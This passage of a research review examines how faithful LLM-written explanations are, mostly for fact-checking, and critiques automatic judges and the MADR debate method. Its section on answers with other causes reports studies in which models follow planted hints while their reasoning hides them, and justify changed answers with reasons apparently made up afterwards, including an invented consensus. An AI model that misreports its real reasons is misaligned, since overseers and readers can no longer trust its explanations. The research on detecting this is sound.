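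Explanations changed with the labels even when the verdict didn't. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of about 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, between explanations with and without labels. These distances are hard to believe. They are defined as (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity of the two texts, so 0.75 means a cosine of −0.5, and two explanations of the same comparison should be much more alike than that. In the tests with padded or more confident wording, the distances were only 0.08 to 0.28. The higher figures may be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure the paper also defines.

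The effect on verdicts was mixed. With the original labels, all the measured movement was towards the summary the labels favoured. With swapped labels, judges that gave only a verdict hardly moved towards the newly favoured summary. This pattern would appear if any label pushed the judges towards the same summary, whatever the label said.

Their proposed remedy has clearer support. It requires judges to write notes with quoted passages first, and doesn't let them edit the notes later. In one test, judges saw swapped labels, gave a verdict, and then saw the true labels. Ordinary judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, while judges with locked notes did so in only 5% to 22%. The judges with locked notes called 82% to 94% of unlabelled pairs a tie, so perhaps they just had fewer preferences to revise. But judges that used the same criteria without locked notes also called 71% to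 84% of pairs a tie, and they still changed their verdicts in 76% to 82% of cases. It remains to be seen whether locked notes would help with fact-checks, because the labels showed who supposedly wrote a summary, not whether a claim was true, and the results have no confidence intervals.

A mismatch between verdict and evidence probably doesn't explain most of the flawed explanations that Kim and colleagues found, because both the verdicts and the evidence came from PolitiFact and should usually have agreed. A direct test would give one model the same claims with the correct verdict, a false verdict or no verdict, vary how much of the evidence it saw, and count the unsupported statements in its explanations.

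### Knowledge from training

A model can also draw on what it learned in training. It may add a remembered fact that S doesn't contain, or replace something in S with what it remembers.

Devasier's example about Amy Coney Barrett may be a case of the first. The model gave 26 September 2020 as the date of her confirmation, but that was the day Donald Trump announced her nomination, so the model may have remembered a real date and attached it to the wrong event. Bordea reports that Llama 2's hallucinations were often correct information that the evidence lacked. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work in which models kept predicting a text's sentiment after researchers had removed every word that expressed it.

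In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested whether models replace information in their input. They took facts of local interest from Czech and Slovak Wikipedia articles and made two altered versions of each set. In the counterfactual version, they swapped names, dates and places for others of the same type, and in the fictional version, they used made-up ones. They then had nine open-weight models write the facts as sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

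Another model, Kimi K3, scored the results from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the input. Across the 912 sets of facts with all three versions, the average was 4.49 for true inputs, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for counterfactual ones. The gap between true and counterfactual inputs was 0.049 points, or about 1% of the scale. It was statistically significant, but it may come from how Kimi K3 scores. On a sample that people had also scored, Kimi K3 scored results from true inputs 0.35 points higher than the human annotators did, but results from counterfactual inputs only 0.16 points higher. That 0.19-point difference is about four times the gap.

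With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the gap was 0.177, so a study that used only DeepSeek would have reported an effect more than three times as large. On examples that the researchers had not used to tune the judge's prompt, DeepSeek agreed with people much less than Kimi K3 did (a weighted kappa of 0.35, against 0.71).

The models also had to label each input as true, fictional or counterfactual. The table shows how often Kimi K3 found unsupported information in the output, grouped by the label that the model writing the output gave the input.

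| Size of model | Judged true | Judged fictional | Judged counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Medium | 1.3% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Small | 3.6% | 12.8% | 7.2% |

The large models added almost nothing, even to inputs they judged wrong. The smaller models added something more often when they judged the input wrong, but the sets of facts differ between columns, so that judgment may not be the cause.

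In a few clear errors, the model contradicted the facts it was given. Given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the historically correct year. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl hadn't been born yet. Adding an instruction to treat all the facts as authoritative changed the average score by only −0.012.

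The experiment may understate the problem for well-known claims, because a model can't replace an input with a fact it doesn't know. Kochelka and colleagues deliberately chose obscure facts to avoid data that models had already seen, and even the best model classified only 54.2% of the inputs correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing. Still, the large models averaged 4.92 on inputs they called counterfactual and 4.94 on those they called true, so they mostly wrote what the input contained even when they thought it was wrong.

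In fact-checking, additions may be a bigger problem than replacements. The inputs of Kochelka and colleagues contained everything the models needed, whereas a fact-checker's evidence often leaves out facts that the model learned in training. GPT-3.5-Turbo was probably trained on many articles about PolitiHop's claims, and any details it added from them would be true but unfaithful to S. One could test for this by deleting a well-known detail from the evidence and checking how often the explanation still includes it.

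### Scattered evidence and long answers

Most PolitiHop claims need more than one sentence of evidence, and each extra sentence gives the model another chance to connect facts incorrectly. It may attribute one person's statement to someone else, or treat two events as cause and effect because they appear in the same article.

Bordea found that models made more errors on claims that needed information from several sources. Models also tended to overlook small qualifications. One claim was that a ship, the MV Bessel, ran aground in 1972 at the second-largest island in the Mediterranean. When Bordea added that this happened in the summer, the models still called the claim supported, although the evidence didn't mention a season. Most models also judged claims about periods of time to be true if they overlapped even slightly with the evidence.

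In the study by Kochelka and colleagues, faithfulness generally fell as the number of facts in the input rose from one towards nine. Models sometimes combined parts of the input wrongly, such as by reversing a relation or stating a false one between two correctly named things. Large models made each of these errors in at most 1.3% of outputs, about as rarely as they invented information. Small models stated false relations in 4% to 6% of outputs.

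But longer inputs also lead to longer outputs, which have more room for error, so scores would tend to fall with more facts even if the model had no trouble combining them. To show that combining facts is the difficulty, we would need to find that the error rate per statement rises with the number of facts. Longer outputs might also explain the higher error count that Kim and colleagues found with chain-of-thought prompting.

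One error in an explanation probably makes later ones more likely, because a model builds on what it has already written. Devasier took justifications that LLaDA-8B had written for wrong verdicts, masked words such as "true" and "false", and had the model choose a verdict to go with each. Its accuracy was 57.3%, against 97.1% with justifications by human annotators. In another test, Devasier held back the verdict until the model had written 90% of the justification, and accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%. The model had often settled on the right verdict early and then abandoned it as it wrote more of the justification. If several agents work together, one agent's early mistake can also lead to mistakes in another's text. For the same total number of errors, clustering leaves more explanations free of errors than independent errors would, but more errors on average in each of the rest.

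Kong and colleagues, citing earlier work, suggest that longer explanations may become inconsistent with their verdicts because the model's attention is spread over too much text. This is plausible, but testing it would require asking for short and long explanations of the same claims and comparing errors per statement.

### Answers with other causes

An explanation can also misreport why the model gave its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about how that process works. It can therefore write a plausible reason that is not the real one.

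The usual test is to put a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 by adding biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their step-by-step explanations didn't mention it. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave six kinds of hints to two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

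Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, for example, and another presented it as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. Young examined the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% for hints presented as the model's own earlier answer.

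These percentages depend heavily on the method. A different classifier put the overall rate at 82.6%. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, changes to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer, but Young found no consistent relation between length and faithfulness across models.

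Readers often see only the final answer, which usually didn't mention the hints. A keyword search found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but the model was prompted to select one answer, not to list its influences, so a short final answer may omit the hint along with nearly everything else.

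*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint in the prompt. The hint might lead the model to notice a consideration that it then reports accurately, which would make the explanation incomplete but not false. An answer that stays the same with and without written reasoning also does not prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found such stable answers mostly on questions where the model had a strong initial belief, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more likely where the belief was weak.

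*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also reason unfaithfully on ordinary prompts, without planted hints. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely so. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) also found that reasoning models were significantly more likely than other models to mention the cues that influenced them.

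All of this concerns faithfulness to the model's reasoning, since a model that picks an answer because of the professor can still defend it with accurate statements from S. But the two kinds of unfaithfulness can occur together. Young's hints all pointed to wrong answers, so a model that followed one without admitting it had to argue for a wrong answer some other way, with the risks described above. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) gives a clearer example. It asked models to justify answers that they had changed for the worse, and used a language model to sort 3,578 of these justifications. Most gave reasons based on the content of the question, apparently made up after the fact. Some cited other people or a consensus that the prompt had never mentioned. A critic who compares the justification with the prompt could catch the invented consensus, but could not tell from the text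 whether the other reasons had anything to do with the change.

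## Whether automatic scorers and readers notice unfaithful explanations

A loop of criticism and revision can repair only the errors that its critic finds. If the critic misses an invented detail, nothing prompts the reviser to remove it, and if the critic objects to a sound sentence, the reviser may replace it with a worse one. Most studies of refinement also use a model to score the explanations. If the scorer overlooks unsupported statements, it will give high marks to both the first draft and the revision, and only the reader can then catch the errors.

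### How a model produces a score

Researchers mostly use LLM judges and entailment checkers as automatic scorers. Entailment checkers are usually much smaller models trained to decide whether a source supports a sentence.

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) sets out a method for LLM judging that many later studies adopted. The prompt describes the task and the criterion, for example consistency with the source on a scale from 1 to 5. The model first writes its own evaluation steps, such as reading the article and comparing the summary with it. These steps then go into the prompt with the source and the text to be graded, and the model fills in a form with a score.

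Models nearly always answer with a whole number, and often with the same one, so many texts end up tied. To get finer scores, Liu and colleagues average over the answers the model might have given:

score = Σ p(s) · s,

where s runs over the possible scores and p(s) is the probability that the model writes s. If a model writes 5 with probability 0.7 and 4 with probability 0.3, the score is 4.7. GPT-4 did not reveal its probabilities at the time, so they sampled 20 answers for each text and used the frequencies instead.

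They also found a possible bias in GPT-4, which gave higher average scores to summaries by GPT-3.5 than to summaries by freelance writers, even for articles where human judges preferred the writer's version. The differences were small, with all the averages between 3.75 and 4, and the human judges hardly agreed with one another. But if models do favour text like their own, a reviser could raise an explanation's score by making it sound more like a model's writing, without removing any errors.

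*MiniCheck* (2024) describes an entailment checker that takes a document and a sentence and returns a score between 0 and 1. The sentence counts as supported if the score is above 0.5. With several documents, the checker uses the highest score, so one supporting document is enough. To check an explanation, one would run the checker on each sentence and call the explanation faithful if every sentence passes. A sentence that combines facts from two documents would fail unless the checker received both documents together.

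The researchers designed the training data to teach the checker to combine sentences, which the Foxworthy claim also requires. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when taken together, then worked them into a document. Leaving out one of the two sentences produced a very similar document that no longer supported the claim. A second method started from real documents. GPT-4 summarised a passage in one sentence, and the researchers deleted the passage's sentences one at a time and recorded which deletions left the summary unsupported.

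*MiniCheck* reports that its largest model, with 770 million parameters, did almost as well as GPT-4 on ten datasets labelled by people, with a balanced accuracy of 74.7% against 75.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported sentences that the checker passes and the share of unsupported ones that it catches, so guessing gives 50%. Checking about 13,000 examples cost $0.24 with the smaller model and $107 with GPT-4. On a dataset of answers to experts' questions, both scored only about 59%.

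When few sentences are unsupported, a critic with a balanced accuracy of 75% raises mostly false alarms. Suppose it passes 75% of supported sentences and catches 75% of unsupported ones, and 5 sentences in every 100 are unsupported. It will flag about 4 of the 5 unsupported sentences, but also about 24 of the 95 supported ones. Roughly six out of seven flags are then false alarms, and a reviser that acts on all of them will mostly rewrite sentences that were already supported.

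The small checker also gives no reasons, whereas a critique has to explain what is wrong. Splitting a sentence into separate facts and checking each one can locate the error, but this lowered the largest version's accuracy by 1.4 points.

### Near-perfect scores for flawed explanations

Kim and colleagues used G-Eval with GPT-4 Turbo to score explanations by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judge graded either single sentences or the whole explanation, with or without the list of nine error types, which gave four settings. They compared zero-shot prompting, chain-of-thought prompting, self-refinement and their own method, Multi-Agent Debate Refinement (MADR), in which two models debate the critique before a third revises the explanation. The last column shows the percentage of explanations in which human annotators found no errors.

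| Method | Sentences, no list | Sentences, with list | Whole text, no list | Whole text, with list | Faithful according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4.87 | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.92 | 20% |
| Chain of thought | 4.86 | 4.91 | 4.76 | 4.96 | 5% |
| Self-refinement | 4.70 | 4.86 | 4.89 | 4.81 | 20% |
| MADR | 4.82 | 4.99 | 4.88 | 4.97 | 30% |

Every average score is between 4.70 and 4.99 out of 5. If the judge gave whole-number scores, the zero-shot average of 4.92 means that at most 8% of those explanations scored below 5, yet people found errors in 80%.

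The judge also ranked the methods differently from the annotators, who put chain-of-thought prompting last. The judge scored it above zero-shot prompting in three of the four settings. The gaps are too small for either ranking to mean much, but a study with only the automatic scores could have reported that chain-of-thought prompting made the explanations slightly more faithful.

Some of the mismatch comes from the design. The scores are averages over the whole test set, while people read 20 explanations per method. Annotators counted an explanation as unfaithful if it contained one small error, but a judge might reasonably give it 4 or even 5 out of 5. The judge's prompts also contained only the evidence and the explanation, whereas the annotators saw the claim and the verdict too. This makes it harder for the judge to detect irrelevant evidence or a weak link to the verdict, both among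 the nine error types. Still, these differences can hardly explain why the judge found almost nothing wrong.

To compare the judge with people more directly, Kim and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree. In its simplest form, we take every pair of items and check whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

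A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation, and −1 means reversed rankings. Without the list of errors, GPT-4 Turbo's tau was 0.008 for whole explanations and 0.105 for sentences. With the list, it was 0.128 for whole explanations and 0.150 for sentences.

To see how weak 0.15 is, suppose people rank seven explanations from 1 (most faithful) to 7 (least faithful), and the judge puts them in the order 4, 1, 6, 3, 7, 2, 5. The judge agrees with people on 12 of the 21 pairs and disagrees on 9, so tau is 3/21, or about 0.14. People's second-best explanation comes sixth in the judge's ranking, and their second-worst comes third. If we used this judge to choose the better of two explanations, it would be right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

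Kim and colleagues recommend scoring by sentence with the list of errors because that gave the highest tau, but the evidence is thin. They report no confidence intervals. If they used all 80 explanations that people had read, the standard error would be about 0.08 (ignoring ties), so a tau of 0.15 would be barely distinguishable from zero, and the differences between the best three settings could easily be due to chance.

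Ties also affect the result, because Kim and colleagues used tau-c, a version of tau in which tied pairs add nothing to the agreement but still pull the value toward zero. If nearly every explanation gets a 5, tau-c stays close to zero however well the judge orders the rest. An average over several sentences can take more values than a single score, so scoring by sentence may have raised tau partly by breaking ties.

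The judge's poor performance was specific to this task. On QAGS, a benchmark of news summaries with human labels for factual consistency, Liu and colleagues reported an average tau of 0.525 for G-Eval with GPT-4. If there were no ties, this would mean that G-Eval and the human labels ranked about 76% of pairs in the same order. Many of those summaries came from older systems, whose errors may have been easier to spot, and the human labels did not cover relevance or overgeneralisation, which the list of nine error types includes.

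### What newer scorers can do

By December 2025, automatic detection had clearly improved. *FaithLens* tested general models and specialised checkers on deciding whether a document supports a statement, using twelve datasets. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines missed errors and false alarms and weights the supported and unsupported classes equally. Of the twelve datasets, HoVer is the closest to PolitiHop because its claims require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

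| Model | Average of 12 datasets | HoVer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 80.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 82.9 |
| FaithLens (8 billion parameters) | 86.4 | 82.9 |

GPT-5.2 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o on the same test, and FaithLens, a small model, matched GPT-5.2. Checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. These scores can't be compared with the 2024 balanced accuracies because they use a different measure and a cleaned version of the data. Another team had found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabelled.

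FaithLens also writes a reason for each decision, which makes it a more plausible critic than MiniCheck. In training, it received a reward if its explanation led an untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters to the right label. People compared its explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 examples and found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases, GPT-4o's in 12%, and neither in the rest. But an explanation can lead a reader to the right label for the wrong reason, so the reward doesn't guarantee that FaithLens identifies the actual error.

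The human labels that such tests rely on are doubtful. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check 235 summaries from QAGS and 1,600 from SummEval, another benchmark of news summaries. Each model had to give a reason and quote the first unsupported phrase. Two of the researchers then reviewed all 41 QAGS cases, and 100 of the 242 SummEval cases, in which the two models and the original label did not all agree. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases for QAGS and 55 of 63 for SummEval.

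With the revised labels, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on QAGS rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. Both models' accuracy on SummEval rose to about 91%, but these estimates assume the 142 unreviewed cases would have turned out like the reviewed ones.

These gains probably overstate the models' performance. The reviewers saw the models' reasons before deciding, and a fluent reason can persuade people even when it is wrong. If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote that included both models settled the decision. The reviewers also never looked at summaries on which the models and the original label agreed, so they couldn't find errors that all three had missed.

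Figures from Atasoy and colleagues imply that 132 of the QAGS summaries counted as hallucinated after the review. GPT-5 Mini missed 22 of them and Gemini missed 8, while each model wrongly flagged only one sound summary. This balance is better for a critic than the one in the MiniCheck example above, because nearly every objection would be justified, but GPT-5 Mini would still miss about one flawed summary in six.

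None of this tests explanations of verdicts. Marinov (2025), in *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, did so with 350 PolitiFact claims. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, chose a verdict for each claim and explained it. Marinov then scored the explanations with four metrics:

- G-Eval, with the same Llama model as the judge
- FactCC, a small classifier trained on artificially corrupted sentences
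- UniEval, a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about the quality of a text
- QAGS, here a method that turns the explanation into questions and looks for the answers in the evidence

The metrics hardly agreed with one another, with no correlation between any two above 0.12 in absolute value. Marinov also compared the scores with how closely each explanation resembled the journalist's own. The highest correlation was 0.23, for FactCC, and G-Eval's was only 0.04. This comparison is hard to interpret because an explanation can be faithful to the evidence without resembling the journalist's.

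A more telling test added one to three sentences to each explanation that were on topic but absent from the evidence, which should have sharply lowered a good metric's scores. After three such sentences, G-Eval's average fell from 0.95 to 0.87 of the maximum, while the averages of the other three metrics stayed the same or rose slightly. (The legend of Marinov's plot doesn't seem to match the order of the averages, so these values are matched to the metrics using averages reported elsewhere in the thesis.) FactCC and UniEval scores did drop sharply when the added sentences were about an unrelated subject. These two metrics seem to detect a change of subject more easily than an invented claim that fits the topic, but models that explain verdicts are more likely to produce the invented claim.

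Marinov had no human labels for faithfulness and used a small model to grade its own work, so these results don't carry over to a judge like GPT-5.2. The pessimism of 2024 is now only partly justified, because recent models are much better at deciding whether a document supports a single statement, and those available in late 2026 are probably better still. But none of these studies compared a recent judge with human annotations of verdict explanations, the test that GPT-4 Turbo failed. Differences of a few hundredths of a point on a five-point scale remain poor evidence that one refinement method beats another. Judges that compare two texts side by side have their own weaknesses, such as a preference for the text in one position, which appeared in the VERITYGATE study of refinement.

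### How explanations affect readers

Readers might catch errors that automatic checks miss. In *Beyond Detection* (AAAI 2026), Han, Ma and colleagues tested how readers respond to explanations produced by a debate between agents. Their system, ED2D, runs on GPT-4o. One team of four agents argues that a claim is true and another team argues that it is false, using evidence from Wikipedia, and a panel of judge agents picks the winner. ED2D gave the right verdict on 77.9% of 448 claims that Snopes had checked between January and June 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended.

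The researchers recruited 200 native English speakers and split them into two groups of 100. The first group saw claims that ED2D had judged correctly, and the second saw claims it had misjudged. Within each group, 25 people saw only the claims, 25 also saw ED2D's verdict with the debate and its evidence, 25 saw the Snopes explanation instead, and 25 saw both. Everyone judged ten true and ten false claims, with a bonus for accuracy. They knew that some explanations might come from AI and be unreliable.

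The table shows the percentage of claims that people judged correctly.

| Claims | ED2D's verdict | Claim only | With ED2D | With Snopes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Right | 63.6 | 80.4 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| True | Right | 67.4 | 81.2 | 88.8 | 92.4 |
| False | Wrong | 59.6 | 42.0 | 81.2 | 68.0 |
| True | Wrong | 68.8 | 52.0 | 82.8 | 75.6 |

When ED2D was right, its explanations raised readers' accuracy by 14 to 17 percentage points. Han and colleagues call this comparable to the effect of the expert explanations from Snopes, although those did better by 5 points on false claims and almost 8 on true ones. They report significant differences across the conditions, and if that applies to every pair of conditions, Snopes was significantly better than ED2D.

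When ED2D was wrong, people's accuracy fell by about 17 points. Their belief in the false claims rose from 3.80 to 4.44 on a seven-point scale, and they became more willing to share them. Their belief in the true claims fell from 4.28 to 2.95. Also reading the Snopes explanation helped, but people who saw both explanations still did 13 points worse on false claims and 7 points worse on true ones than people who saw only Snopes.

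ED2D thus moved people towards its verdict by a similar amount whether the verdict was right or wrong. From its success rate on the 448 claims, we estimate that people who read its explanations would judge about 73% of the claims correctly, compared with 65% for people who saw only the claims. If they simply accepted every verdict, they would be correct on about 78%, so what readers learned from the debate did not let them identify ED2D's mistakes reliably enough to do better than that.

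The experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict, because nobody saw ED2D's verdict alone. Han and colleagues also didn't check whether the explanations were faithful to the retrieved evidence, so the results don't measure how well readers detect unfaithful statements.

The explanations may have had a lasting benefit. When people in the first group later judged ten new claims without explanations, those who had read ED2D's explanations got 75.9% right, compared with 66.9% for those who had seen only claims. The paper gives 78.6% for Snopes readers, but this must be a mistake, since they got 78.4% of the true claims and 84.8% of the false ones right, which averages 81.6%.

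Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested more directly whether a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, a property they call error verifiability. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a test of maths and English judged answers from a set of 40, half of them wrong, to competition-style maths problems. Each student judged eight answers without the model's justification and eight others with it.

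The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. Each condition had 152 judgements, so the difference is only four correct judgements, which is too few to show that justifications do harm. There is also no sign that they help, even though the justification of a wrong maths answer usually contains a mistake that a careful reader could find. These students could often solve the problems themselves, and people who can't may respond differently.

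To study more models than people could judge, Zhu and colleagues replaced the students with three language models and defined a balanced score. They first sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without the justification. They then show the justification and calculate the share of correct judgements in each group. The score is the plain average of the four:

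v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP).

v_FP covers wrong answers that the rater had accepted without the justification, and v_TN covers wrong answers that the rater had rejected. v_FN covers right answers that the rater had rejected, and v_TP covers right answers that the rater had accepted. A rater who accepts everything gets 0 on v_FP and v_TN and 1 on v_FN and v_TP, for a v_bal of 0.5. Without this balancing, the same rater would score very well whenever the model being judged was usually right.

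Across seven models and five benchmarks, the most accurate models tended to have the lowest v_bal, mainly because raters accepted more of their wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models through their training. In one, Tulu 3.1, raters caught 71.7% of the hard-to-spot errors on simple maths problems before the model was trained on preferred responses, and 60.2% afterwards. They suggest that this training makes all justifications more fluent, including those for wrong answers. The lower scores could also arise because more accurate models fail mostly on harder questions, where errors are harder to see however the model explains itself. Sorting answers into only two levels of difficulty may not fully correct for this.

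The language models are also an imperfect substitute for people. Zhu and colleagues describe the models' agreement with the students as high, but the kappa was only about 0.5 in the settings the study used. When the models had to answer immediately, justifications raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%, but models that could reason first reached 85.0% without justifications.

The results most relevant to refinement come from rewriting justifications. Making a justification more structured, more formal or simpler did not consistently help raters, and on simple maths problems it lowered v_bal for every model tested. Two other methods worked because they added information. On maths problems, a model compared the justification with other attempts at the same question and wrote any disagreements into the text as doubts, which raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08. This didn't reliably help on factual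 questions, where v_bal rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each statement and the rewritten justification marked the doubtful ones. Raters may simply have followed those marks, in which case the gain depends on how good the checker is.

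## The 2024 experiment with two debating critics

Kim and colleagues first tried self-refinement and found that imprecise critiques led to misguided revisions. They concluded that the critiques needed fixing, so they developed Multi-Agent Debate Refinement (MADR), which uses two debating critics.

The idea of a debate came from Du and colleagues, who in 2023 had several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. In MADR, the debaters revise their critiques instead, and the explanation changes only once, after the debate. Kim and colleagues expected the debate to reveal more errors and remove mistaken objections.

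### The steps and the prompts

As before, C is the claim, S the evidence, L the verdict and E the explanation. We can write D₁ and D₂ for the two debaters, J for the judge, R for the refiner, and F₁ and F₂ for the debaters' lists of errors and fixes. MADR then runs as follows:

1. A model drafts the explanation from a zero-shot prompt: E = M(C, S, L).
2. Each debater reads the draft and lists errors and fixes: F₁ = D₁(C, S, E) and F₂ = D₂(C, S, E).
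3. The judge compares the lists. If J(F₁, F₂) = True, meaning that they agree, go to step 5.
4. The debaters read each other's lists and rewrite their own: F₁ becomes D₁(F₁, F₂) and F₂ becomes D₂(F₂, F₁). Return to step 3, or go to step 5 after N exchanges.
5. The refiner rewrites the draft using both lists: E* = R(F₁ + F₂).

The plus sign means that one list follows the other. Kim and colleagues don't report N, the cap on exchanges, or print the judge's prompt. If a debate reaches the cap, the lists go to the refiner whether or not they agree. No agent checks E*, so any error the refiner introduces stays in.

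The judge tests whether the debaters agree, not whether they are right. In the algorithm, J receives only the two lists, without the evidence or the draft, so it cannot tell whether a listed error is real. It therefore cannot detect a mistake that both debaters make, such as listing the same nonexistent error or missing the same invented detail.

The debaters are therefore more useful if they examine the draft in different ways. In the paper's text, Debater 1 works from the typology of nine error types, and Debater 2 looks for anything that might make the explanation unfaithful, without the typology. But the prompts that Kim and colleagues print give both debaters the typology at the start and tell them to use the predefined error types.

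The prompts differ mainly in the order of work. Debater 1 has to find potential errors and then sort them into types, while Debater 2 has to find errors that belong to the types. If anything, this gives Debater 1 more freedom, the opposite of what the text describes. Perhaps the paper prints the wrong prompts, or perhaps "without the typology" loosely describes a search that comes before the sorting. The printed prompts are nearly the same, and both critics were presumably GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that wrote the explanations.

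Neither prompt mentions that the draft might have no errors. Under both, the debater must list all the errors, with an exact quotation and a specific fix for each, so a debater that finds none has no obvious way to report that. The self-refinement prompt at least begins with an error count, which could be zero.

For the exchange, the prompt tells each debater to look for mistakes in its own list by comparing it with the other one, add any valid points from the other list, and rewrite its own without copying. A list can therefore grow or shrink, and it matters a great deal which of these happens. Take the critic from our earlier example, which is right about 75% of sentences, supported or not, when 5 in every 100 are unsupported. Two such critics, working independently, could end up with very different lists:

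| Final list | Unsupported sentences caught (of 5) | Supported sentences flagged (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| One critic alone | 3.8 | 24 |
| Everything that either critic flagged | 4.7 | 42 |
| Only what both critics flagged | 2.8 | 6 |

If the debaters pool their objections, the refiner receives nearly every real error but also many false alarms. Keeping only the objections they share removes most of the false alarms, along with some real errors. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so using them as debaters brings both results closer to those of a single critic. The judge accepts either list equally because the debaters agree in both cases.

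### The Foxworthy debate, round by round

Kim and colleagues print one debate, slightly abridged, about the claim that Jeff Foxworthy wrote the "run by idiots" list. The debaters had the longer version of PolitiFact's article and the verdict "false". The draft began with four statements, after which the paper cuts it off:

- The claim is labelled as false.
- The claim suggests that Foxworthy wrote the list.
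- The claim is inaccurate and misleading.
- There is no credible evidence to suggest that he wrote it.

Debater 1 called the wording of the statement about credible evidence too definitive and proposed saying that there is currently no credible evidence available. Debater 2 objected to the statement about what the claim suggests, arguing that the claim "falsely attributes" the list to Foxworthy and does not suggest that he wrote it. The printed parts of the two debaters' lists had no objection in common. The judge returned False.

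In the second round, each debater kept its own objection and added the other's. The judge now returned True, and the refiner received the two objections. According to the revised explanation, the claim "falsely suggests" that Foxworthy wrote the list, and "as of now" there is no credible evidence that he did.

Debater 2's objection was wrong. The claim in PolitiHop reads "Says Jeff Foxworthy wrote a list of examples", so the draft reported it correctly. Attributing a list to someone means saying that he wrote it, and the debater's replacement sentence still included the words "suggesting that he wrote it". The objection seems to confuse what the claim says with whether it is true. The debater also labelled it an intrinsic entity error, although the draft sentence gets no name, number or date wrong.

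Debater 1 had a better case, since "no credible evidence" goes slightly further than PolitiFact's failed search. The closest of the nine types is overgeneralisation, but the debater called the phrase an extrinsic event error, which would mean the draft had added an event.

The proposed fix missed the problem because the words "as of now" limit only the date, while PolitiFact's finding is limited by how its reporter searched. The phrase may even make the sentence worse, because an article from November 2019 can't support a statement about what evidence exists today. A faithful version would say that PolitiFact's reporter searched online and found no credible evidence that Foxworthy wrote the list.

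The other change, from "suggests" to "falsely suggests", is faithful to the article, which says that the post falsely attributed the list to Foxworthy. But the draft had already called the claim inaccurate. The refiner also dropped the statement giving the verdict and the one calling the claim inaccurate and misleading, though neither debater had criticised them. The only refinement prompt in the paper tells the model to change just what the feedback asks for. It appears under self-refinement but mentions feedback from two agents, so both methods probably used it.

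After two rounds, the debaters had agreed on one error that didn't exist and one that was arguable, and their revision is about as faithful as the draft. Kim and colleagues present the example as evidence that debaters can correct errors that self-refinement misses. Self-refinement did do worse on the same draft. Its critic reported only the same false alarm about what the claim suggests, calling it an intrinsic entity error in one line and an extrinsic noun-phrase error in the next. The self-refined version then replaced "no credible evidence" with "no evidence", which is further from what PolitiFact wrote.

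The self-refinement critic and Debater 2 separately made the same mistaken objection, and Debater 1 accepted it immediately. We can't tell from one example how often this happens, but the example shows why agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence that an objection is sound.

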